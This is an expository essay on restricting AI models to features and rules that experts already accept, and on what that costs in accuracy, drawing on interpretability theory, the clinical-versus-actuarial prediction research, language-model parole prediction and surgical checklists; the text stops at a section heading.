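# Constraining AI Explanations to Rules Experts Already Use, and What It May Cost in Capability

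## What it means to hold an AI explanation to experts' rules

An AI system that makes predictions for professionals can draw on anything in its data. One way to keep such a system open to inspection is to require that it predict, or account for its predictions, only through features and rules that experts in the field already accept. An expert-approved feature is a measurement, sign or concept that experts accept as relevant to the judgement at hand. Professionals can check claims made in these terms, as a doctor can check a claim about a patient's temperature. But a system limited to these terms can't use any useful patterns in the data that no expert has named. The accuracy loss from the requirement is how much worse the constrained model predicts than the best unconstrained model given the same data. This loss can be zero, or even negative if the constrained model predicts better.

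*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for explanations that language models write, opens with two models that give the same correct warning of high risk of sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can quickly damage the organs. One explanation cites the patient's age, 37, and visible distress. The other cites a temperature of 102°F (about 39°C), a raised heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a standard set of signs of body-wide inflammation. Clinicians would recognise the second explanation as their own kind of reasoning and would give little weight to the first. Age matters in sepsis, but the criterion that the benchmark's experts approved concerns patients over 65, so an age of 37 doesn't explain the warning.

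If a hospital insists on explanations like the second one, it may get a different model, or the same model with differently worded explanations.

### Where the requirement can bind

The hospital could start with the inputs and delete from the records every item that its clinicians do not accept as relevant. If they reject the patient's postcode, for example, the model never receives it and cannot use it. This works for tables of named measurements, but it works badly for surgical images because surgeons cannot approve or reject individual pixels. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) points out that surgeons talk about safety in terms of organs and anatomical structures, while a model trained on surgical images takes in pixels.

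A constraint on the form of the rule limits how the model combines its inputs, without changing the inputs themselves. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), a philosophical study of machine learning in medicine, gives several examples. An additive model sums separate contributions from its features, and a sparse model uses few features. A monotone constraint lets the prediction move in only one direction as a given feature rises and the others stay fixed, so that a higher fever can never lower the estimated risk. Predictive checklists are stricter still, flagging a case when at least M of N yes-or-no items are true.

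Another option is a concept bottleneck model, which receives every pixel but must first predict concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a particular lesion is present. It then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone.

Finally, the hospital could require the written explanation to give only approved reasons, without restricting how the model makes its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the clearest case, in which a separate component trained on explanations that people wrote produces the text. Nothing makes that text reflect how the model reached its answer. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers is a less clear case, since a rule about the text may also change the answer, but even there the answer need not follow from the text.

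So constraints on inputs, form and internal concepts restrict the prediction itself, but a constraint on the explanation does not. If only the wording of the explanations has changed, a claim that expert-friendly explanations don't reduce accuracy is therefore trivially true.

### Plausible, faithful, expert-aligned

People use "good explanation" to mean at least three things. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Expert alignment, which Havaldar and colleagues set out to measure, is how closely the claims in an explanation match criteria that experts consider relevant.

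An explanation can have any of these without the others. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would trust the answers that came with highlighted words. Yet the highlights don't show how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend.

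Expert alignment is closer to plausibility than its name suggests. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words a model highlights with the words people highlighted, as Jacovi and Goldberg note in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). Scoring an explanation against experts' criteria is a more demanding version of the same comparison, with better-qualified people and a written standard. It can show that the sepsis explanation about temperature and heart rate is medically sound, but not that the model based its warning on them.

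Adding a test for faithfulness remains difficult. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argued in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations assess plausibility. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

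Poor alignment is ambiguous too. Grote observes that when a model relies on something outside the clinicians' criteria, it can be hard to tell whether it is using an artefact of the data or a real pattern that people had missed. A rule that admits only approved reasons excludes both. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between alignment and accuracy.

### How to count accuracy

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the common performance measures to one model, ADNEX, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

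The simplest measure is the share of cases classified correctly. If doctors treat every estimate of 10% or more as "high risk", ADNEX classifies 710 of 894 tumours correctly (414 malignant and 296 benign), or 79%. The errors are 164 false alarms and 20 missed cancers, but this measure treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. It also makes models of rare conditions look better than they are. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a rule that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time.

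AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated without a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. A coin toss scores 0.5, perfect ranking scores 1, and ADNEX scores 0.91. Because AUC depends only on ranking, dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

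Mean squared error depends on the size of the estimates. It is the average, over all patients, of the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for malignant, 0 for benign). For probabilities, it is called the Brier score. A perfect score is 0, and a model that estimates 50% for every patient scores 0.25. The same calculation works for predicted quantities, such as grades or prices.

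At a threshold other than 50%, a model with the wrong probabilities can have a higher share correct than a model with the right ones. The journal version of the same study, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), extends this warning to every measure built on yes-or-no classifications, except where the threshold equals 50% or the true frequency of the condition. The example that follows uses a 50% threshold, so the share correct does not have this problem there.

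### Two features and two hospitals

In this invented example, a hospital's patients fall into four groups of equal size by whether they have feature A and whether they have feature B. The hospital's doctors approve feature A but not feature B. A rule has to answer yes or no for each patient, and its best answer for any group is that group's more common outcome.

| Group | Risk at first hospital | Risk at second hospital | Best rule on A alone | Best rule on A and B |
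|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 10% | 70% | no | no |
| B only | 70% | 10% | no | yes |
| A only | 60% | 90% | yes | yes |
| Both A and B | 90% | 60% | yes | yes |

Both rules come from the first hospital's data. Patients without A there have an average risk of 40%, so answering "no" is right for 60% of them. Patients with A have an average risk of 75%, so "yes" is right for 75%. The rule on A is therefore right 67.5% of the time. A rule that may also use B changes only the answer for patients with B alone. It is right for 90%, 70%, 60% and 90% of patients in the four groups, or 77.5% overall. Keeping to the approved feature therefore lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. It also gives worse results on the other measures. If each model outputs the risks it has learned, AUC is 0.68 with A alone and 0.82 with both features, and mean squared error is 0.21 with A alone and 0.16 with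 both.

At the second hospital, the effect of B is reversed. The rule that uses both features is right 30%, 10%, 90% and 60% of the time in the four groups, an average of 47.5%. Saying "yes" to everybody would do better, at 57.5%. The two-feature rule's AUC drops to 0.36, worse than a coin toss. The rule that uses only A still scores 67.5%, because averaging over B gives the same risks as before.

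No one could have predicted this collapse from the first hospital's data, so more data from that hospital would not have helped. Accuracy fell because the old rule was reused at the second hospital. B is still informative there, and a new rule fitted to that hospital's data on both features would again be right 77.5% of the time.

The restriction is worthwhile only if more than a third of future patients come from the second hospital. At a third, the two rules tie at 67.5%, and below that, using B is better.

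### When a restriction costs accuracy and when it helps

The first hospital illustrates a general result. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining what makes a model interpretable and treat the demand for it as a restriction on which models the learner may choose. Write H for all the models under consideration, H<sub>I</sub> for the permitted ones, and R* for the lowest error rate that any model in a set can reach. Then

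R*(H) ≤ R*(H<sub>I</sub>)

because anyone free to choose from H can still choose a permitted model. A rule on A alone is just a rule on A and B that ignores B. With unlimited data from a population that never changes, then, a restriction can never raise the best achievable accuracy. At most it costs nothing.

A model learned from limited data is rarely the best one in the set. Its error is the lowest error possible within the set plus the extra error from learning on a finite sample. Restricting the set can't lower the first part, but it may reduce the second. If the example had twenty more unapproved yes-or-no features, there would be over four million possible groups. A hospital with 5,000 records would have no patients in nearly all of them, so a rule that treats each group separately would mostly be guesswork. The rule on A would have 5,000 records for two groups. As the number of records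 grows, this advantage fades, but any increase in the lowest possible error remains.

Dziugaite and colleagues add that finding a good rule in a prescribed, readable form can be computationally intractable, even when a longer, less readable equivalent is quick to learn. More data will not remove this difficulty.

This theory assumes that future cases come from the same population as past ones, so it doesn't cover the second hospital. In medicine that assumption often fails. Grote notes that hospitals differ in how they label data, in their patients and in the cameras they use, and warns that a model can perform worse in another hospital in the same city. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a simulation with much the same structure as the two-hospital example. They generated an outcome from one causal feature and a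 set of other features, then trained one model on the causal feature alone and another on all the features. The model trained on all the features performed better while the other features kept their effect, but the restricted model performed better when the sign of that effect flipped.

A restriction on form may help with a different kind of change, in which the underlying relationship stays the same but the new cases lie in a region that the training data never covered. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested this on 40 datasets by cutting connected regions out of the training data. They compared LightGBM, a popular and much more flexible method based on decision trees, with a model that adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. The additive model lost less accuracy on the unseen regions. They did not test reversed effects, so the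 result is not evidence either way about a feature like B.

The best evidence so far suggests that real populations don't often change in ways that make a model with restricted inputs more accurate than an unrestricted one. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt took 16 prediction tasks, including sepsis, and used published research and expert advice to pick out the features that clearly cause the outcome. In every task, models with all the features were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, in both the original population and the new one. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Their simulations suggest that a population has to shift strongly before the causal models become more accurate.

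Machlanski and colleagues reply that the tests did not include the danger the restriction guards against. In the three datasets they examined, chosen for having the largest gaps, many of the supposedly causal features were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most, while many of the others changed little. The two-hospital example also shows that a feature's effect may not hold in a new setting even if experts approve of the feature. If A reverses instead of B, the rule on A falls to 32.5%, while the rule on both features does better, at 52.5%.

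Experts may also approve features that are not causal. Fever does not cause an infection, so a strict causal test would exclude it, but no doctor would. For sepsis, Nastl and Hardt's strict list kept 5 of 40 features, while a looser list of arguably causal ones kept 39. Across the tasks, the looser lists did at least as well as the strict ones, within the margin of error. An expert panel's list could fall anywhere between the two, so their result is a warning about short lists more than a measurement of how much performance is lost by requiring expert approval.

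## Clinical and actuarial prediction: choosing the evidence and combining it

How much capability a model loses when it is limited to approved features depends partly on how well experts choose those features. Psychologists have gathered evidence on this for about a century, mostly while debating whether professionals or formulas are better at predicting what people will do. Their studies separate choosing the evidence (deciding what to look at and how to record it) from combining it into a prediction, two jobs that a doctor or a parole officer normally does together. Limiting a model to approved features relies on experts to choose the evidence, and requiring it to weigh those features as experts do relies on them to combine it as well.

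### Meehl's question

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release or whether a depressed patient will die by suicide without hospital care. Professionals usually made these predictions by clinical judgement, weighing the evidence in their heads. Meehl asked whether actuarial prediction, which applies a fixed rule or formula to recorded data, would be more accurate.

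Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out Meehl's conditions for comparing clinicians with formulas. The question must have a small set of possible outcomes, such as yes and no, and the clinician and the formula must have the same data. Predictions are scored by their average over many cases, so a correct prediction counts the same whether it came from insight or luck. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

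The data can include a clinician's impressions, as long as someone has recorded them in a form that a formula can use. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl defined the two methods as ways of combining a given set of data, and their examples of data included interviewers' ratings.

Meehl's earliest example came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the state's parole board in the 1920s. Burgess picked out 21 factors, including a man's age, his type of offence, whether he had offended before and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

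Burgess also compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. Of the men the first psychiatrist expected to keep parole, 85% did, compared with 80% for the second. Both were less accurate about violators. Of the men they expected to break parole, 30% of the first psychiatrist's and 51% of the second's did. With ten favourable factors as the dividing line, 86% of the score's predicted successes kept parole and 51% of its predicted violators broke it, so it about matched the better psychiatrist on each count. The score also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

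In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled many such comparisons in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. In Recht's breakdown of their 136 comparisons, the formula was ahead by at least five percentage points in 46%, the two sides were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result. Of its 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinicians. Because ties are common in both reviews, they mainly show that formulas are seldom less accurate than clinicians.

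Much of this record is old. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of methods for judging a person's risk of offending. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for clinicians' predictions. In 2025 Viljoen and Goossens reported a new meta-analysis of 31 studies, covering 45,673 risk judgements, that included only direct comparisons of risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. The tools still predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, even after accounting for the risk of bias.

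### Why averages favour the formula

Some of Meehl's contemporaries thought it was confused to apply group statistics to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because his future depends on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the medical version of this argument ten years later. If every patient were unique, he argued, doctors would have no basis for choosing a treatment, since they also go by what happened to earlier patients.

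Recht's explanation of the formulas' success does not depend on who was right. It needs only the average score. Take N people. Person i has recorded data x<sub>i</sub> and an outcome y<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 otherwise. A forecaster gives each person a prediction p<sub>i</sub>, and a scoring function S(p, y), which both sides accept in advance, sets the cost of predicting p when the outcome is y. The forecaster's result is the average cost:

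S<sub>avg</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> S(p<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)

Under Meehl's rules, two people with identical data get the same prediction. The sum therefore splits into groups of people who share the same data x. Write n<sub>x</sub> for the size of a group and q<sub>x</sub> for the share of its members whose outcome was 1. Then

S<sub>avg</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> (n<sub>x</sub>/N) [ q<sub>x</sub> S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q<sub>x</sub>) S(p(x), 0) ]

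Each bracket contains the prediction for one group only, so the way to get the lowest total is to minimise each bracket separately. Apart from the scoring function, the only thing that matters in a bracket is q<sub>x</sub>, the outcome rate among people with the same data. For the Brier score, where the cost is (p − y)², the bracket works out as

(p − q<sub>x</sub>)² + q<sub>x</sub>(1 − q<sub>x</sub>)

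The best prediction is q<sub>x</sub> itself. The remaining q<sub>x</sub>(1 − q<sub>x</sub>) is an error that no forecaster with the same data can remove.

Suppose 100 parolees have identical files and 30 of them reoffend. Predicting a probability of 0.3 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. A psychiatrist follows a hunch instead and predicts 0.2 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half. If the two halves reoffend at the same rate, the psychiatrist's average error is 0.22. If the hunch is sound, and 20% of the first half and 40% of the second reoffend, it falls to 0.20. But then the psychiatrist has used information that the files leave out, and Meehl's conditions require both sides to have it.

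Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric determines which procedure is best before anyone makes a prediction. He describes the contest as rigged because its designers select problems with machine-readable data and simple outcomes, score the answers statistically, and then find that statistical methods perform best.

The complaint describes the rules fairly, but the algebra does not fully support Recht's claim that formulas win almost by definition. The rates q<sub>x</sub> are those of the people whose outcomes the forecaster is trying to predict, and nobody knows them until afterwards. A real formula estimates them from earlier people, and Recht himself notes that this can go wrong when the formula uses too few or too many features, when values are missing, or when the population changes faster than anyone updates the formula. A clinician looking at the same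 file could in principle make better estimates, and it took decades of contests to establish that clinicians rarely do.

The derivation also takes the data as given, but a list of approved features determines which data are used. A longer list splits people into finer groups and can lower the remaining error. At the first of the two imaginary hospitals described earlier, mean squared error was 0.21 with the approved feature alone and 0.16 with both features. These figures are the averages of q<sub>x</sub>(1 − q<sub>x</sub>) over the groups.

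### Formulas that imitate the judge

Formulas whose weights don't come from past outcomes have done surprisingly well, though Recht's argument gives no reason to expect much from them. Dawes collected the evidence in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested the model of the judge, a formula that imitates an expert's predictions. He used the predictions of 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from 11 personality questionnaire scores whether each of 861 patients would turn out to be neurotic or psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Because he fitted it to the psychologist's own answers and not to the patients' eventual diagnoses, it could capture only how that psychologist tended to use the scores. The formula was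 more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 26 of the 29 cases.

An equation known as the lens model shows how a copy can do better than the person it copies. It uses correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one. As Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, present it, the judge's accuracy is

r<sub>a</sub> = G R<sub>e</sub> R<sub>s</sub> + C √((1 − R<sub>e</sub>²)(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²))

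Here r<sub>a</sub> is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes, and R<sub>e</sub> is the same correlation for the best linear formula. R<sub>s</sub> measures the judge's consistency, as the correlation between the judge's predictions and those of a linear formula fitted to them. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when the judge's typical weights are good. C covers what the judge knows that neither formula captures.

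With invented values of 0.5 for R<sub>e</sub>, 0.9 for G, 0.7 for R<sub>s</sub> and zero for C, the judge's accuracy is about 0.32. The model of the judge applies the same weights consistently, so R<sub>s</sub> drops out and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Poor weights therefore lower accuracy by 0.05 from the best formula's 0.5, and inconsistency lowers it by about another 0.13. The judge would need a C of about 0.22 to match the model. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), report that earlier research typically found C to be at or near zero. This means that judges' departures from their usual weights in particular cases seldom reflect much insight.

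In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan asked how much of the copy's success came from the judge's weights. They replaced the weights with random ones but kept their signs, so that a variable that should raise the prediction still did. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of five datasets. They also tried putting all the variables on a common scale and giving them the same weight. The table gives the predictions' correlations with the true outcomes. The last column shows the results for linear formulas whose weights researchers fitted to outcomes in one part of the data and tested on another.

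| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
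| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The experts' weights were no better overall than random ones. Dawes explains that bad weights do little harm to a linear formula's predictions as long as the signs are right. If two unrelated variables X and Y are on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y reverse their relative importance, yet the two formulas' predictions still correlate at 0.80. So the experts helped by identifying whether each variable raises or lowers the prediction, but their views on relative importance added little.

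Whether fitted weights predict better than equal ones depends on how many cases there are per variable. Equal weights did better on the students, where the Illinois data had nine people per variable. They did a good deal worse on the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 per variable (0.34 against 0.46). Dawes estimates that fitting starts to help at roughly 15 or 20 cases per variable. Like other restrictions on a model, equal weights help most when data are scarce. Most machine learning today has far more than 20 cases per variable when the variables are a short list of clinical signs.

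Equal weights can also be used for decisions where nobody has outcome data. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping power, injury to the person shot and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal, and the city accepted the bullet this procedure selected. The episode shows that people on opposing sides can accept such a procedure, but not that the procedure was accurate, since no one had an outcome to check it against.

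Dawes knew of one published study in which models of the judges did not outperform the judges themselves. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the models did better than their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

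### Consistency without skill

The early studies used few real experts. Graduate students made the predictions in both rows about grades, and the admissions committee's figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 Oregon students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year. Later research on hiring partly addresses this shortage. Kuncel and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions, and made sure no formula had information the human assessor lacked. Formulas improved on the experts' overall judgements of future job performance by more than 50%, even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations.

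To look more closely at what goes wrong, Yu and Kuncel obtained records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, in three separate samples. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, group discussions, tests and simulated office work. They had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as communication, leadership and motivation, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well these overall ratings and formulas combining the seven scores predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

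They ran two kinds of random formula, 10,000 times each. The consistent version drew one set of seven positive weights per run and applied it to every candidate, while the inconsistent version drew a new set for each candidate.

| Correlation with later job performance | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
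| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One set of random weights for all | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B, all 10,000 consistent random formulas were more accurate than the experts in both samples. The experts there did about as well as someone who weighed the evidence differently for each new candidate. The result was weaker at Company A, where the consistent random formulas beat the psychologists in 77% of runs, but by very little on average, and equal weights did only slightly better than the psychologists. The last row somewhat overstates the formulas' accuracy, because Yu and Kuncel fitted those weights to the same candidates they tested them on.

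The inconsistency may reflect differences between psychologists rather than changes in how each one weighed the evidence. Between 23 and 30 psychologists worked on each sample. If each used the same weights throughout, but those weights differed between psychologists, the pooled ratings would have been inconsistent in much the same way. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to distinguish the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters for a model trained to imitate a group of experts, because the training data contain the inconsistency either way.

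### How well do experts choose?

Dawes concluded from the research that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. If so, it makes sense for experts to name the features and for the weights to be fitted to outcome data. A model built this way may lose little capability, and it should lose less than one that also copies the experts' verdicts.

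The part about copying has good support. In the four rows of the first table that allow the comparison, weights fitted to outcomes gave a correlation 0.07 to 0.15 higher than the model of the judge did, and 0.18 to 0.24 higher than the judges themselves did.

There is less evidence that experts choose the right features. The best comes from a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded the features they saw and then rated the severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them with a statistical formula. The doctors had identified useful features but combined them poorly. In such cases, restricting a model to features that experts approve would sacrifice little capability.

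Other evidence supports the use of experts' lists and casts some doubt on the idea that experts can't combine evidence well. In structured professional judgement, an evaluator rates a fixed list of research-supported risk factors and then forms an overall view without a formula. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a summary for forensic psychologists, reports that this method predicts violence about as well as actuarial tools do. One of the reviews it cites covered 68 studies and 25,980 people. In another, of 113 studies, structured judgement did especially well when researchers used the evaluators' overall ratings instead of adding up the scores for each factor. Perhaps much of the error in unaided judgement comes from considering different factors in different cases, which a fixed list prevents. The literature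 is biased, though, with studies by a tool's designers reporting predictive accuracy about twice as high as independent studies did.

These comparisons don't measure what experts leave out. Every column in Dawes's table uses the same inputs, so the highest figure in a row is a ceiling only for those inputs. When a university dean complained that a correlation of 0.4 was hardly better than the admissions committee's 0.2, Dawes replied that squaring those figures gives 16% of the variation in outcomes against 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the remaining 84% was predictable. Luck surely accounts for a lot of what happens to 20-year-olds, but the only way to find out how much is to give a formula more evidence and see whether its predictions improve, which these studies didn't do.

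Researchers or test designers, rather than the judges, had usually chosen the inputs. Each of the 11 questionnaire scores in Goldberg's study measured how closely a patient's answers resembled those of patients with a known disorder, so the scores already incorporated statistical comparison with past patients before any psychologist saw the data. Libby's bankers, who asked for their own ratios, are the exception. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of notes on the debate, also raises the concern that clinicians may not know which factors drive their decisions. This need not hurt accuracy, since a sign can predict well even if the doctor who names it never pays attention to it, but it means a list of approved features may not describe how experts reason.

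The largest gap in these studies is that none of them tested a formula on raw images or signals. People had coded nearly all the data first, reducing biopsies to a handful of recorded features and days of interviews and exercises to seven scores. Dawes's confidence that a model can't replace the expert in deciding what to look for was reasonable in 1979, when no available model could analyze raw data, but it is not evidence about models that can do so.

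### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. A clinician who notices the leg will lower the estimate to nearly zero, but a table with no entry for broken legs will still give 90%.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but he wanted their accuracy checked. When a clinician says a case is different, someone should write that down and later count how often such claims were right. If the clinician does worse than the table even in the cases that seemed special, the hospital should follow the table. He therefore concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word".

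Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose a yes-or-no formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and one case in a hundred has a broken leg that makes the formula certainly wrong. A clinician who overrides the formula only in that case gains one correct answer per hundred. Each mistaken override of an ordinary case reverses an answer that was 80% likely to be right, for an expected loss of 0.6 correct answers. Two mistaken overrides for each real broken leg therefore more than cancel the gain. Yu and Kuncel expect clinicians to make too many mistaken overrides, because broken legs are rare by definition and make such good stories that people see them where there are none.

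This weakness makes people less willing to accept formulas, even where the formulas are more accurate. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though, as far as he knew, no clinician had ever outperformed it.

The broken leg is a harder problem for a model restricted to approved features than it was for Meehl. Nobody listing predictors of cinema attendance would think to include broken legs, yet everyone would accept a broken leg as relevant once it came up. Experts can recognise more relevant evidence than they can list in advance, so a model restricted to their list loses some evidence they would have approved. One remedy Yu and Kuncel mention is to add the expert's overall judgement to the formula as another variable. Its weight then depends on how well that judgement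 has predicted past outcomes, which is another form of Meehl's track record.

### From coded facts to transcripts

A language model can read the whole file, including details that no one thought to code. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) tested this on parole, which Burgess had also studied. They asked seven language models to judge the risk of rearrest from 113 transcripts of parole hearings, and compared them with an actuarial model, a machine learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate than the actuarial model, although no one had trained it on arrest outcomes for the task.

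This reverses the usual result, but it doesn't overturn Meehl's finding, because the two sides had different data. GPT-5 may have done better because the transcripts contain evidence that the 91 variables lack, because it combined its evidence better, or both. Its result also probably overstates its ability a little, because it was the best of seven models tested on 113 cases.

Two studies from neighbouring settings suggest that choosing the evidence matters more than combining it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a test on criminal defendants in which a language model received only the usual coded variables and no text, so it could contribute only general knowledge about reoffending. The model's predictions added nothing to what a conventional statistical model had already extracted, though the variables predicted very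 little. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) covers low-security correctional facilities, where the coded variables were again few and weak, but measures that a language model derived from residents' exchanges predicted reoffending well. The populations differ and neither study set out to compare choosing with combining, so this is only a hint. It does point to a loss in capability from limiting a model to coded variables, which Dawes's table could not have shown because all of his formulas had the same coded variables as the judges.

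Even a parole transcript is partly the work of experts, because board members decide what to ask. But GPT-5 was not limited to a list of approved factors, and its written justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. A board that wanted to add the missing evidence to its list therefore could not rely on the model's explanations to identify that evidence.

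## What medical checklists change when people follow them

Psychologists found that experts lose much of their accuracy by weighing different things in different cases. A checklist is the simplest remedy. Hospitals have tried checklists on a large scale in surgery and intensive care, and less often in diagnosis. These lists remind people what to do or consider but, unlike predictive checklists, don't calculate anything.

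### How a list helps a skilled team

The best-known example is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, which Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). Surgical teams go through its 19 items during three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any known allergy. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if the operation calls for them. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms aloud that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete.

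Surgeons already know the steps on the checklist, which is meant to keep people from forgetting them or doing them at the wrong time. Before the checklist was introduced at the eight hospitals in the study, patients who needed preventive antibiotics got them at the right time in only 56% of operations. Three hospitals had to move the job from the ward, where delays were common, to the operating theatre.

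A checklist also gives junior staff a reason to speak up. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) quotes a junior doctor in England who inserted catheters "with just a pair of gloves" because the consultant did it that way and allowed nothing else. In another unit, senior nurses watched insertions with a checklist in hand, and the consultants encouraged them to interrupt, even when a consultant was doing the procedure.

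The surgical checklist sets a minimum, so a surgeon who has completed all 19 items can still act on anything else they know or notice. Restricting a model to approved features instead sets a maximum on what it can take into account.

### Large effects in Michigan and in eight hospitals

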